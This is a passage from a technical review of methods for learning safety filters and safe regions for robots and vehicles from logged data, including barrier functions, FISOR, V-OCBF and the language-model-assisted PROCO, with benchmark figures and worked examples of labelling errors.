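Tabbara and Sibai compared their filter with an older one from *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023), which needs only safe demonstrations. The older method first trains a model of how likely the demonstrators were to take each action in each state. At each recorded state, it draws random actions, keeps those that are unlikely under the model, and predicts where each leads after one time step. It labels the predicted states "unsafe", meaning unlike the demonstrations, and trains a barrier function with the safe, unsafe and ascent terms.

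The designer still has to supply knowledge of what is safe. Castañeda and colleagues require that no demonstration contain a state from which the system will fail, even if it has not failed yet, so whoever collects the data must judge whether failure can still be avoided from each state. They collected the data for a simulated car in a corridor by hand to make sure it met this requirement.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot and a simulated car, using images as input, and it worked well in both cases. A robot whose controller headed straight for its goal spent 46.7 per cent of the time in collision or outside the room without the filter, and 0.28 per cent with it. For the car, the filter cut the time in collision from 81 to 1.6 per cent. Each figure comes from 20 simulations. They point out that training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of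 points, so it does not guarantee that the system will stay in any particular region.

### Collisions and speeding in tests

With positions as input, neither the plain nor the conservative filter had a collision in 500 runs with each controller, so the conservative term made no measurable difference to safety. The two filters' collision rates did differ with images as input. The table gives the percentage of these image-based runs with at least one collision, from 50 runs for each pair of controller and filter.

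| Controller | No filter | Plain | Conservative | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | not reported | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Imitates all trajectories | 36 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Imitates safe trajectories | 22 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 29.0 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 34.7 |

The in-distribution filter has a worse average collision rate than no filter because the unfiltered average leaves out the goal-seeking controller, which accounts for most of the collisions with that filter. Over the two imitating controllers alone, the average is 29 per cent with no filter, 11 with the plain filter, 0 with the conservative one and 12 with the in-distribution one. The conservative filter is still the best. For those controllers, it reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 95 to 90 per cent, while the plain filter reduced it to 73 per cent.

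Much of this gain depends on a change to conservative Q-learning, which normally lowers the scores of unrecorded actions and raises those of recorded ones. Tabbara and Sibai remove the part that raises scores, so that the labels, not the conservative term, determine the scores of recorded states. When they restored that part, the collision rate for the two imitating controllers averaged 29 per cent, the same as without a filter. One possible reason is that the recorded step after a "safe" state may be a crash, in which case the restored part would raise the score of a failure.

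Tabbara and Sibai state that their method has no formal guarantee of safety or of staying close to the data. The safety results they report are therefore measured violation rates. Zero collisions in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The speed-limit tasks have a weaker standard of success. The reported cost is the number of time steps above the limit in an episode, divided by 20, and a controller counts as safe if its cost is below 1. On Swimmer, averaged over five controllers, the cost was 1.49 (about 30 steps of speeding per episode) without a filter, 2.34 (47 steps) with the plain filter, 0.59 (12 steps) with the conservative filter and 5.1 (102 steps) with the in-distribution filter. The conservative filter cut violations by 60 per cent and reward by 6 per cent, but 12 violations per episode is still far from never failing. The method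 of Zheng and colleagues, which learns its safe region from a failure function, had a cost of 0.01 but also earned less reward.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For Swimmer and Hopper, Tabbara and Sibai trained three barrier networks, chose the best settings for each and kept the best version saved during training. If they judged "best" by test runs, a designer who has only logged data could not do the same. In a separate test on a simulated ground vehicle, Tayal and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over the plain filter. They measured 92.5 per cent safe episodes for the plain filter, 92.9 for the in-distribution one and 93.6 for the conservative one. Their own method, which learns from a failure function, reached 98.3 per cent.

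### When neighbouring states get opposite labels

The in-distribution filter did worst in the easiest task, which used positions as input. It averaged 34.5 per cent collisions, and only 5.8 per cent of runs reached the goal. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to how close together the recorded trajectories lie. An unlikely action moves the point a fraction of a unit off its path, and the method labels the new position unsafe. If another recorded trajectory passes through that position, the method also labels it safe. Images from different trajectories tend to lie further apart, so these conflicting labels are rarer in the image version.

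Where safe and unsafe labels conflict, the sign of B depends on the share of each kind of label found there and on the weights of the safe and unsafe terms, w_safe and w_unsafe. Suppose a small region contains a share p of all the safe labels and a share q of all the unsafe ones. While B is between −ε and ε, raising it reduces the safe term in proportion to p and increases the unsafe term in proportion to q. If the network is flexible enough to fit the region, training therefore moves B to ε when w_safe × p is larger than w_unsafe × q, and to −ε otherwise. In the position task, w_safe was 1.0 and w_unsafe was 1.2.

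Because p and q are shares of each class, the rarer label counts for more. In a log with nine safe labels for every unsafe one, a single unsafe label outweighs ten safe ones. If a designer mislabels states at random, a region of real failures keeps its negative score until more than 91 per cent of its labels are "safe", while a harmless region turns negative once about 9 per cent of its labels are "unsafe". Random mistakes in this loss therefore mostly err toward caution. But when the designer labels by contact, a doomed state and all its neighbours get the same wrong label, so there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh it.

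Tabbara and Sibai also tested the worst case of the clash with a variant they call "Extreme iDBF". They drew random actions at each safe state and labelled every resulting state unsafe, however likely the action. On Swimmer, the average cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with one, or from about 30 steps of speeding to 138. With a larger network, the cost was still 6.63. On Hopper, the cost rose from 0.74 to 1.02, and to 1.90 with the larger network.

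The earlier result that marking extra states as unsafe preserves the guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumed an exact computation, which would at worst leave no permitted states. A learned filter still outputs an action, which it chooses using the slope of B. If almost identical states have opposite labels, that slope can point in any direction. Tabbara and Sibai suggest a related cause, citing earlier evidence that a network generalises poorly when unfamiliar and unsafe actions are both assigned high costs. Either way, a designer who trains a barrier function can't assume that extra "unsafe" labels are harmless.

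### Spreading a few labels to the rest of the data

Labelling every state is a lot of work, and the states just before a crash are the hardest to judge. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels the states of collision-free trajectories safe and the collision itself unsafe. It initially leaves the nine time steps before the collision (1.8 seconds in the paper's simulations) unlabelled.

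For each unlabelled state during training, a second network proposes the action that leads to the highest B among familiar states. The method labels the state safe if the predicted next state has B > 0 and resembles the training data, and unsafe otherwise. To test for resemblance, Yu and colleagues train two classifiers with different thresholds and reject any state on which the classifiers disagree.

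Apart from the resemblance test, this rule is the definition of viability applied one step at a time, so it can find doomed states that a person would have missed. It also spreads labelling mistakes from one state to another. Suppose a recording stops while the car is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The recording contains no crash, so the state gets a safe label, although the car needs 10 m to stop. Full braking for 0.2 seconds takes a car from an unlabelled state, 11.1 m from the wall at 11 m/s, to this mislabelled one, so the rule labels the earlier state safe as well. If the data contain the states in between, nine such steps back from the mislabelled state extend the safe label to a car 35 m away at 19 m/s. From every one of these states, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s or faster.

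A wrong "safe" label spreads more easily than a wrong "unsafe" one, because a state is labelled safe if any one action leads to a supposedly safe state, and unsafe only if even the best action fails. The resemblance test guards against the network guessing a high score for a state it has never encountered, so it does not help when the mislabelled state is in the data. Yu and colleagues also assign no labels during the first tenth of training and recompute them as training continues. A label caused by a temporary network error can therefore disappear, but one caused by a designer's wrong label is likely to stay.

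Yu and colleagues disagree with Castañeda and colleagues about the ascent term. A barrier function B needs only one action in each state that satisfies the inequality, but the ascent term applies the inequality to every recorded action that ended safely. Castañeda and colleagues see this as an advantage because the filter then allows as many actions as the data support. Yu and colleagues argue that it is wrong when several controllers or a human driver produced the data, since some drivers brake late and fitting their actions distorts B. They apply the inequality only to the proposed safest action. In their simulations, the standard method did worse once the data came from varied controllers, which supports their view for mixed logs.

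Yu and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot among pedestrians, using 40 minutes of manual driving as data, 25 of them from failed runs. It succeeded in 93.3 per cent of 30 runs. A plain barrier function succeeded in 46.7 per cent, and the best of three standard navigation programs in 86.7 per cent, or two fewer runs than their method. They attribute every failure of their method to pedestrians who moved in ways the data did not contain, and say they aim for better performance than existing methods, not a complete guarantee.

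### How many labels are wrong at racing speed

A *geometric label* records only whether a state is inside an obstacle. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) measured how often such labels are wrong for a small simulated race car, and replaced them with *viability labels*. From each state, they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres for 1.5 seconds: three strengths of braking, each with six steering patterns, and four swerves at full throttle. The simulation included the limits on how fast the steering and motor respond. A state was labelled safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear of the obstacle.

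Of 12,000 states sampled around an obstacle, 8.57 per cent were unsafe by geometry and 10.95 per cent by viability. The geometric labels therefore missed more than a fifth of the unsafe states, and 2.60 per cent of the states they marked safe could no longer avoid a collision. That share was 0.34 per cent at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37 per cent above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the unsafe region extended about 1.5 m beyond the obstacle in the direction of approach.

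These viability labels are estimates. A manoeuvre outside the list of 22 might save a state labelled doomed. With a single manoeuvre, 6.53 per cent of the geometrically safe states counted as doomed. The figure fell to 2.61 per cent with 18 manoeuvres and barely changed after that, so a longer list would probably not save many more states. The simulation also uses a learned model of the car, whose predicted position is typically off by 8.5 cm after one second, so labels near the boundary could be wrong in either direction.

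The network that learns the labels adds its own errors. Vamsi and colleagues measured how often it scored unsafe states as safe, using states held back from training. With the threshold at zero, the rate was 1.70 per cent for obstacles and 1.81 per cent for the track's walls. Raising the threshold to 0.1 cut the rates to 0.076 and 0.038 per cent. At 0.2 they found no errors, so they used that margin when racing. Such a margin can compensate for the network's errors in reproducing its labels, but not for errors in geometric labels themselves. A network trained on geometric labels learns to score doomed states as high as safe ones, so a higher threshold would not separate them.

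On 200 new track layouts at 4 m/s, a standard planner crashed or left the track 12 times on its own and never with the filter. A barrier function written by hand for a simpler model of the car resulted in 70 such failures, because the model left out the real limits of the tyres and motor. Vamsi and colleagues counted the states that geometric labels get wrong, but they did not race a filter trained on those labels, so they did not measure how many crashes the errors would cause. When no action satisfies the barrier inequality, their filter can relax it at a penalty, which keeps the filter running but rules out a proof that the car stays in the safe region.

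Viability labels, like the tube, are specific to the car that produced them. In a test where the car had 70 per cent of its original grip and the filter was unchanged, it crashed or left the track in 1 of 16 layouts, compared with 7 for the planner alone.

### The last half second before a crash

Labels can also be wrong when people work backward from recorded accidents. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, used simulated videos of crashes based on real accident reports. They identified the first frame of each collision by hand and labelled that frame and everything after it unsafe. In the five frames (half a second) before the collision, they labelled the states safe but the actions unsafe. They labelled all earlier states and actions safe.

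For a car heading straight at a wall, half a second is the right length at only one speed. If the car holds its speed of v metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s², its states become doomed v/10 seconds before impact. That is half a second at 5 m/s and a full second at 10 m/s. At 10 m/s, both the states and the actions in the first half of the doomed stretch are labelled safe, and the states in the second half are still labelled safe. A car that can also swerve has more time in some accidents.

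Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the states just before a collision might already be unsafe. They also note that a reckless action gets a safe label if it happens not to cause a crash.

They tested three ways of training a filter on the recorded videos, without letting any filter control the car. The two barrier methods recognised between 26 and 63 per cent of the unsafe states from images, and at most 54 per cent of the unsafe actions. The third method classifies actions directly, without a model of the dynamics. At its best it recognised 92 per cent of the unsafe actions, but it then accepted only 27 per cent of the safe ones. All these percentages measure agreement with the labels, so a filter that correctly classified the last half second before an unavoidable crash as unsafe would score lower on safe states than one that classified the car as safe until impact.

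## A failure function alone: learning the safe region from logged data

Training on labels requires someone to work out in advance which states make failure unavoidable. The designer has much less to do if an algorithm works backward from each failure to the states that lead to it, because the algorithm then needs only a margin function ℓ, such as the distance to an obstacle or the gap between a robot's speed and the limit. Tabbara and Sibai suggest this kind of backward calculation for datasets that have a failure function but no labels.

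Tayal and colleagues do it with a method they call V-OCBF, which learns a barrier function B from recorded steps.

### An update that needs no model

They start from a condition that the safety value satisfies in continuous time:

min( max over u of ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), ℓ(x) − B(x) ) = 0.

This means that B is never above the margin, and that wherever B is below the margin, the best action keeps it constant. Checking the condition directly would require the dynamics f and g, so Tayal and colleagues replace the rate of change of B with the difference between its values at two successive states, x and x′, divided by the time step. The time step can then be dropped, because dividing by it doesn't affect whether the smaller of the two terms is zero. This gives the familiar recursion B(x) = min(ℓ(x), max over actions of B(x′)). Each recorded step already contains x and x′.

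They add the discount γ to rule out false solutions, and then they drop the maximum over actions, because it would include actions that nobody took. The training target for a recorded step becomes

target = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min( ℓ(x), B(x′) ).

If B fitted the average of these targets, it would measure how safe the system is when it keeps behaving as it did in the log. A state from which most drivers braked too late would then look unsafe, even if a few stopped in time.

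### Three drivers in the same state

*Expectile regression* moves B from the average toward the best recorded outcomes. It multiplies the squared error by τ when the target is above B and by 1 − τ when it is below, with τ between 0.5 and 1. At τ = 0.9, the loss for an estimate that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount.

Suppose three drivers pass through the same state, 4 metres from a wall. One brakes hard and reaches a state of value 1. The other two brake less and reach states of value −1 and −3. The state is viable, because hard braking works. With γ close to 1, the three targets are 1, −1 and −3, and the loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls on B balance:

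τ(1 − B) = (1 − τ)(B + 1) + (1 − τ)(B + 3).

At τ = 0.5 the solution is the average, −1, so failure from this state looks unavoidable. The solution rises to 0 at τ = 0.8 and to 0.45 at τ = 0.9, so at 0.9 the state counts as viable. At τ = 0.99 it is 0.94, close to the best recorded outcome.

The rarer the good action is, the higher τ needs to be. If one driver in twenty brakes hard and the other nineteen reach states of value −1, τ = 0.9 gives −0.36, so a viable state is wrongly judged doomed. This error is on the safe side, but the update passes it back to earlier states, so the learned safe region can be much too small.

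Now suppose all three drivers braked equally hard, and the outcomes differed because the road was dry for one and wet for the others. The targets are the same, so B is again 0.45 at τ = 0.9. This time the state isn't viable, since the only recorded action led to a doomed state two times out of three. Expectile regression treats a lucky outcome as if the driver had chosen it, and a higher τ makes this error worse.

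Tayal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and measure it on public datasets whose transitions are partly random. For the Hopper robot, the cost was 0 at τ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.27 at τ = 0.99. Reward rose from 97 at τ = 0.5 to 770 at τ = 0.9, then fell to 527 at τ = 0.99. They recommend τ = 0.9, but the best setting depends on how random the system is, and a designer with only a log can't run these tests to find it.

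### The model enters when the filter runs

B scores states, but the filter also needs a way to predict how each action would change B. For this, Tayal and colleagues train a separate model on the same log to predict the next state as x + (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u)Δt, where Δt is the time step. They don't use this model to train B, because its predictions for unrecorded actions would distort B's training targets. At run time, the filter uses f̂ and ĝ in the barrier inequality.

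The method avoids unrecorded actions only during training. The filter can choose any permitted action, and for actions outside the log it relies on the model's assumption that an action's effect grows in proportion to its size. That assumption would be wrong for brakes that stop responding beyond a certain pressure.

Tayal and colleagues' formal guarantee covers one step. If B satisfies the undiscounted recursion exactly, then from any state x some action leads to a state x′ with B(x′) ≥ B(x), so at least one action keeps B ≥ 0 if it already holds. The filter also needs exact derivatives to find such an action. They write that the learned barrier "is not a formally verified certificate" and that network and model errors leave the guarantees empirical. They also didn't train it to withstand worst-case disturbances. When no action satisfies the inequality, the filter may violate it at a penalty,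 although they report that this was rarely necessary.

### A vehicle that can steer but not stop

Their main test uses a simulated ground vehicle that moves at a constant 0.6 units per second and turns at up to 1 radian per second. It must reach a goal without touching a round obstacle of radius 0.2. The margin function is the exact distance to the obstacle's edge. The table gives averages over 500 episodes, with five random seeds. All the barrier filters correct the same imitation policy.

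| Method | Safe episodes (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 48.92 | 20.45 |
| Conservative barrier | 93.56 | 49.66 |
| Barrier trained through learned dynamics | 94.64 | 46.40 |
| FISOR | 95.78 | 52.33 |
| V-OCBF | 98.28 | 54.93 |
| V-OCBF, true dynamics in the filter | 99.52 | 55.91 |

FISOR is the method of Zheng and colleagues.

V-OCBF fails in 1.72 per cent of episodes. With the true dynamics in the filter, the failure rate falls to 0.48 per cent, so the learned model accounts for nearly three quarters of the failures. When Tayal and colleagues trained the model for only a quarter of the usual number of steps, the failure rate more than doubled to 3.68 per cent, a loss of safety they call modest. Safety barely changed when they added random noise to the filter's actions, but that test is less informative about model error, because random noise largely cancels out over 100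 actions a second, while a wrong model can err in the same direction every time.

The expectile seems to matter less here than the recursion. With τ = 0.5, which fits the average recorded outcome, 96.53 per cent of episodes were safe, more than with FISOR or any of the filters trained on labels. The paper gives τ = 0.9 for its main experiments, but the 98.28 per cent in its main results matches the τ = 0.99 entry in its sensitivity test. The entry for τ = 0.9 is 97.72 per cent, which would still be the best result among the methods compared.

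The data were also unusually good. Tayal and colleagues steered the vehicle randomly from 1,500 random starting points, so the log contains many more ways of approaching the obstacle and turning away from it than a log of careful driving would.

In another test, a boat crosses a river whose current can be twice as fast as the boat. From some positions upstream of an obstacle, the boat can't avoid drifting into it. V-OCBF kept 97.56 per cent of episodes safe, compared with 88.43 per cent for a plain barrier and 85.78 per cent for FISOR.

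The trained function can differ from the one in the proof, as a geometric example shows. The vehicle's tightest turn follows a circle of radius 0.6. If it is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it must start turning at least √(0.8² − 0.6²) ≈ 0.53 units from that centre to avoid a collision. But with γ = 0.99 and 100 steps a second, the exact solution of the discounted recursion stays positive until the vehicle is about 0.43 units away. Even a perfectly trained function would therefore classify some states as viable when a collision is unavoidable. This error rarely led to a collision, possibly because the filter begins to steer before B reaches zero.

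### FISOR separates luck from choice, but only partly

FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) trains two safety functions instead of one. In the sign convention used here, Q(s, a) fits the average target for an action, and V(s) is a high expectile of Q over the recorded actions. If the three drivers chose different actions, Q is 1, −1 and −3, and V is 0.45 as before. If they all braked equally hard on different road surfaces, Q and V are both −1, the average of their outcomes, and the state correctly counts as doomed.

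But an action that is safe on average can still fail. If two of the outcomes had been 1 and the third −1, Q would be 0.33 and the action would count as safe, even though it leads to a doomed state a third of the time. Guaranteeing that an action never fails would require using the worst outcome instead of the average.

FISOR then gives the policy a different goal depending on the state. In a viable state, the policy maximises reward using only actions with Q ≥ 0. In a doomed state, where some violation is coming anyway, it ignores reward and makes the worst violation as small as possible. In both cases it has to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is a reweighted copy of the behaviour policy:

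- In a viable state, the weight of an action grows exponentially with its estimated reward advantage, and is zero if Q < 0.
- In a doomed state, the weight grows exponentially with the action's safety advantage.

They fit these weighted actions with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over many small steps. Training can be split into separate stages because the safe region depends on the best action available, not on the policy being trained. The dataset must contain both safe and unsafe trajectories.

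FISOR was safer and earned more reward than the conservative barrier in the ground-vehicle test. In Tabbara and Sibai's speed-limit tasks, FISOR again had lower costs (on Hopper, 0.03 compared with an average of 0.31 for the conservative barrier). But its rewards were also lower, at −0.08 on Swimmer and 0.08 on Hopper, compared with 0.30 and 0.28. On this scale 0 is the return of the worst recorded episode, so FISOR did worse on Swimmer than anything in the data. When the conservative barrier corrected a policy that imitated only safe trajectories, its costs on Swimmer and Hopper were 0.03 and 0.05, and its rewards were 0.45 and 0.56. A robot that hardly moves can't exceed a speed limit, so FISOR's low costs in these tasks are weak evidence that it found the doomed states.

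Part of its caution may come from the failure function it uses on these benchmarks. According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which copies the design, the function is built from the benchmark's cost signal. With the sign converted, a state scores 1 if its cost is zero and −25 otherwise, so the designer is supplying a safe-or-unsafe label with a heavy penalty for unsafe states. In an exact calculation with γ = 0.99, this penalty means that a doomed state passes as viable only when the failure is at least 325 steps away, compared with 69 for labels of 1 and −1.

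The penalty also raises the share of good actions a state needs to count as viable under the expectile. Suppose some recorded actions in a state are good, with Q = 1, and the rest have Q = −25. At τ = 0.9, the state counts as viable only if at least 74 per cent of the actions are good. With labels of 1 and −1, 10 per cent would be enough.

### What the 2026 methods change

FOCAL, the latent-guidance paper's method, keeps FISOR's way of learning the safe region but changes how the policy learns from it. FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors in the estimated advantages. If those errors have a standard deviation equal to the temperature, the setting that scales the exponent, the variance of a weight is 1.7 times the square of its mean, and doubling the errors raises this to 54 times. FOCAL instead adjusts its actions directly, toward higher reward in viable states and smaller violations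 in doomed ones. At run time, it proposes several actions and executes the one with the highest estimated reward among those it rates safe. It draws these proposals from a narrower range near the edge of the safe region.

FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the cost limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. FOCAL earned more reward on the two suites of robot tasks, averaging 0.47 and 0.54, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for FISOR. On the driving tasks, it earned about the same reward (0.35 and 0.36) but incurred nearly three times the cost. FOCAL ran 1,000 steps in 1.4 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. The paper states that the benchmark limits the average cost of an episode, so these results don't show that individual states stay safe.

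*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) replaces the numerical safety value with a set of states. The set starts with every state that is not a failure, and each round removes the states from which no action leads back into the set. After k rounds, it contains the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps. Each state is either in the set or not, so failures far in the future don't lose weight as they do under a discount.

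With logged data, a network estimates what share of the recorded actions in a state lead back into the set. The state is kept in the set if the share is at least 10 per cent. In the example of the three drivers, one good outcome in three would be enough. Wang and Zhang prove that this method never labels a doomed state viable if the transitions are deterministic and the network always overestimates the share by less than 10 percentage points. The method also finds every region in which the recorded behaviour stays often enough. If underestimates are at most 5 points, for example, the behaviour must stay in the region at least 15 per cent of the time from every state in it. Nobody can check the error bounds at every state from the log alone.

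They compared the learned sets with an accurate numerical solution for another simulated vehicle that can only steer. Their method was more accurate overall than FISOR, wrongly rejecting 0.62 per cent of the viable states, compared with FISOR's 5.52 per cent. But a larger share of its mistakes were dangerous, because it accepted 0.42 per cent of the doomed states, while FISOR accepted 0.00 per cent.

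Wang and Zhang's method stayed within the cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks. Its average cost was 3 to 4 per cent of the limit, or 0.3 to 0.4 per episode with a limit of 10. Twelve of the tasks still had some measurable cost, so the method did not avoid failure entirely.

Small differences between published costs deserve little weight. On the easy driving task with dense traffic, Wang and Zhang measured a cost of 12.6 per episode for FISOR, while the latent-guidance paper reported 1.25 for the same method.

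Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, drop the requirement that the policy never fail and let it incur cost up to a budget. They learn the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from each state and action, and allow an action only if that cost fits within the remaining budget. In a deterministic environment, the budget falls by the cost of each step, with an adjustment for the discount. When transitions are random, the new budget depends on which state comes next, so a ship that drifts into a position where it must expect at least 5 more units of cost gets a new budget of at least 5, however little it had left.

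Because of that rule, the theorem guarantees that the expected total cost stays within the limit, given exact cost functions and a feasible starting budget, but a single voyage can still exceed it. Brahmanage and Kumar report average costs within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. They also trained a policy on ship movements in the Singapore Strait and tested it in a simulator where the other ships repeat their recorded paths. The policy came too close to another vessel in 26 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for the human crews, and reached its destination in 88 per cent. A rival method came too close in only 11 per cent of runs, but it never reached the destination.

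*Bridging Safety and Performance in Autonomous Systems using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, keeps safety as a hard constraint and learns a value function that combines this constraint with reward. It reports near-zero violations on boat navigation and speed-limit tasks.

### No published test with a wrong failure function

None of these papers reports a test in which the failure function is wrong. Tayal and colleagues vary the network's size, the noise, τ and the quality of the dynamics model, but always train with the exact distance to the obstacle or the exact speed limit. The benchmark tests of FISOR, FOCAL, Wang and Zhang's method, and Brahmanage and Kumar's method use the benchmark's cost signal both to train the policies and to score them. A mistake in that signal would distort the training and the score in the same way, so the results couldn't reveal it.

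The ground vehicle shows what such a test might find. Suppose the designer gives the obstacle a radius of 0.15 instead of 0.2. The margin is then wrong by 0.05 everywhere, and the bound derived for the braking car implies that the exact safety value is wrong by at most 0.05. But the last point at which the vehicle can turn away moves from 0.53 to 0.45 units from the centre, so the position error is larger than the margin error. Requiring B ≥ 0.05 moves this point back to 0.53 if B is exact. As with the braking car, this correction works only because ℓ is a distance and not a two-valued score like FISOR's 1 and −25.

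A missed failure could do particular harm in Wang and Zhang's method. In round k, the method never removes a recorded state that is followed by at least k steps without a violation, whatever the network estimates. Wang and Zhang use this rule because a wrongly removed state can't return, and in their tests the rule lowered cost and raised reward. But it counts only violations of the specification. If the designer forgets to mark a flooded stretch of road and some recorded drivers went through it, the method treats their trajectories as proof that the flooded states are safe and protects those states from removal.

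## A written description and no unsafe data: cost functions from a language model

FISOR finds doomed states by working back from recorded failures, but many logs contain no failures. Xue and colleagues give the example of a robot whose operator stops it whenever it gets too close to an obstacle. The recordings end before the robot breaks any rule, although it would have crashed from some of these final states if the operator hadn't stepped in. The designer can define a collision exactly, but an algorithm has no recorded collisions to learn from.

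### Without recorded failures, every state looks viable

If nothing in the log is a failure, every record has the same margin, say 1. Setting V = 1 everywhere then satisfies the recursion for the safety value for any discount factor. FISOR would classify every recorded action as safe and choose among them by reward alone.

Xue and colleagues measured the effect on 17 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark. In 12 of them, a small robot presses buttons, reaches goals or pushes a box among hazards. The other five, including Swimmer and Hopper, are speed-limit tasks. The researchers deleted the unsafe data from the benchmark's recordings and trained on the rest. They count a policy as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, or 10 unsafe steps per episode.

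FISOR, a method built for safety, was not safe on any of the 17 tasks. Its average cost was 10.70, or 107 unsafe steps per episode. Imitating the same data, with no safety mechanism, gave an average cost of 4.44. FISOR did worse, probably because it had only reward left to optimize. When Xue and colleagues restored a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about 7.

PROCO uses a language model to write a rule for recognising the failures missing from the data, and a learned model of the robot to simulate them.

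### From a sentence to a Python function

The designer writes a description of the constraint and explains what each number in the robot's observation means. In the description for Push2, where the robot pushes a box past hazards and pillars, being within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar is unsafe. The observation contains radar readings in 16 directions, and an object d metres away gives a reading of (3 − d)/3. The language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments, must write a Python function that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. According to the prompt, the function should be "a little more conservative" than the description and also return 1 for states close to a violation.

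PROCO then checks the function against data. The function must mark as unsafe all of the unsafe samples kept aside (up to 100) and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe dataset. If the function fails either check, PROCO sends the percentage back to the language model and asks for a new version, up to ten queries.

For Push2, the first cost function treated a robot within 0.30 m of a hazard or 0.45 m of a pillar as unsafe, and it marked only 2 per cent of the safe data. The next used 0.60 and 0.75 m and marked 40 per cent. The final version used 0.45 and 0.60 m, so it counts a robot 0.4 m from a hazard as a failure, although the designer's description allows that distance.

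This is deliberate over-marking, and the target of 10 to 30 per cent determines its extent. The target does not directly depend on how quickly the robot can stop. Marking 10 per cent of the recorded states takes a wide buffer if the drivers kept well away from obstacles but only a thin one if they often passed close by, even though the robot's stopping distance is the same in both cases.

The unsafe samples revealed a different problem in Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit of 2.3415, that nobody would otherwise have had a reason to suspect. The description and the code were both correct, but the observation records the robot's speed at the end of a time step, and the robot can exceed the limit during the step and slow down again. A function with a 5 per cent safety margin classified 98 of the 100 unsafe samples as unsafe, and one with a 10 per cent margin classified 99 correctly.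 The final version had a 15 per cent margin.

The function returns only 0 or 1, although the radar readings it uses already contain the distance to the nearest hazard. Returning that distance minus 0.3 m would give a proper margin function, so the designer could correct for small errors, as with the misplaced wall. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use the distance in *From Words to Safety*. Their language model converts an instruction such as "keep 0.25 m away from cars" into a template with fields for the object, the buffer distance and any speed limits. A safety filter then computes the safety value over a short horizon from the distance minus the buffer. The designer can read the buffer in the template and change it without retraining. In their tests, a rival method marked such large regions as forbidden that they interfered with the task.

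### Simulating the failures nobody recorded

PROCO trains seven networks on the safe data to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five that predict best on data held back from training. It then starts from recorded states, adds random noise to the action the current policy would choose, and predicts the next state. If the written function marks the predicted state as unsafe, PROCO keeps the simulated step as an example of failure, and otherwise discards it.

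The safety values come from FISOR's recursion, with one change. On simulated steps, PROCO uses the worst next state that any of the five networks predicts:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), min over networks of V(s′) ).

PROCO also relabels all the recorded states with the written function, so those inside the buffer count as failures. It still trains the reward estimates and the policy only on recorded steps. When Xue and colleagues also trained these on simulated steps, the average cost was about the same (0.58 instead of 0.60), but reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

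### Why a wider buffer makes model errors matter less

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO's values identify every doomed state under three conditions:

- There is a number H such that, from any doomed state, every sequence of actions leads to failure within H steps.
- The ensemble is *calibrated*, meaning that for every state and action the true next state is among the ensemble's predictions.
- The discount factor γ is large enough. With labels of 1 and −1, this means γ^H > 1/2, for the reason worked out for the braking car.

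The theorem covers only doomed states, so a function that labeled every state as doomed would also satisfy it. The theorem also describes a much larger computation than PROCO performs. PROCO simulates a single step, while the proof uses simulations of every combination of networks for H steps. With five networks and ten steps, that means almost ten million branches for each sequence of actions.

Calibration is the condition most likely to fail, and Xue and colleagues say it rarely holds in practice. It has to hold for actions that nobody recorded. Five networks trained on the log of gentle braking might all predict that pressing the pedal harder stops the car sooner. If the car can't brake any harder, all five are wrong in the same direction, so taking the worst of their predictions doesn't help.

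A second theorem therefore allows for model error. Let δ bound the error of one predicted step, and suppose that failure is certain t steps after a doomed state. With labels of 1 and −1, the theorem becomes

Q(s, a) ≤ 1 − 2γᵗ + 2tδγᵗ.

The last term is the effect of model error, and it contains t because errors build up from step to step. With γ = 0.99, the braking car's limit falls from 68 steps to 19 when δ = 0.02.

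Over-marking can let the bound identify doomed states earlier. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s that needs 10 m to stop is doomed when it is 9 m from the wall. At 50 steps a second, it hits the wall after 69 steps of full braking, which is too late for the bound to be useful. If the written function marks everything within 6 m of the wall as unsafe, the car enters the marked region after 17 steps, soon enough for the bound to identify it as doomed. However, a car at 10 m/s then needs 16 m of clear road instead of 10 m to count as viable.

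The numbers in this bound are optimistic. The paper measures δ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the step of the proof that adds up the errors is valid only for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to any event. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.02 but the distance is 0.1. The distance can also be large when a model of a robot is nearly right. If the real system is deterministic and the model is always a millimetre off, the distance is 1, its maximum. The theorem gives a good reason to keep simulations short, but a designer couldn't use it to certify a particular robot.

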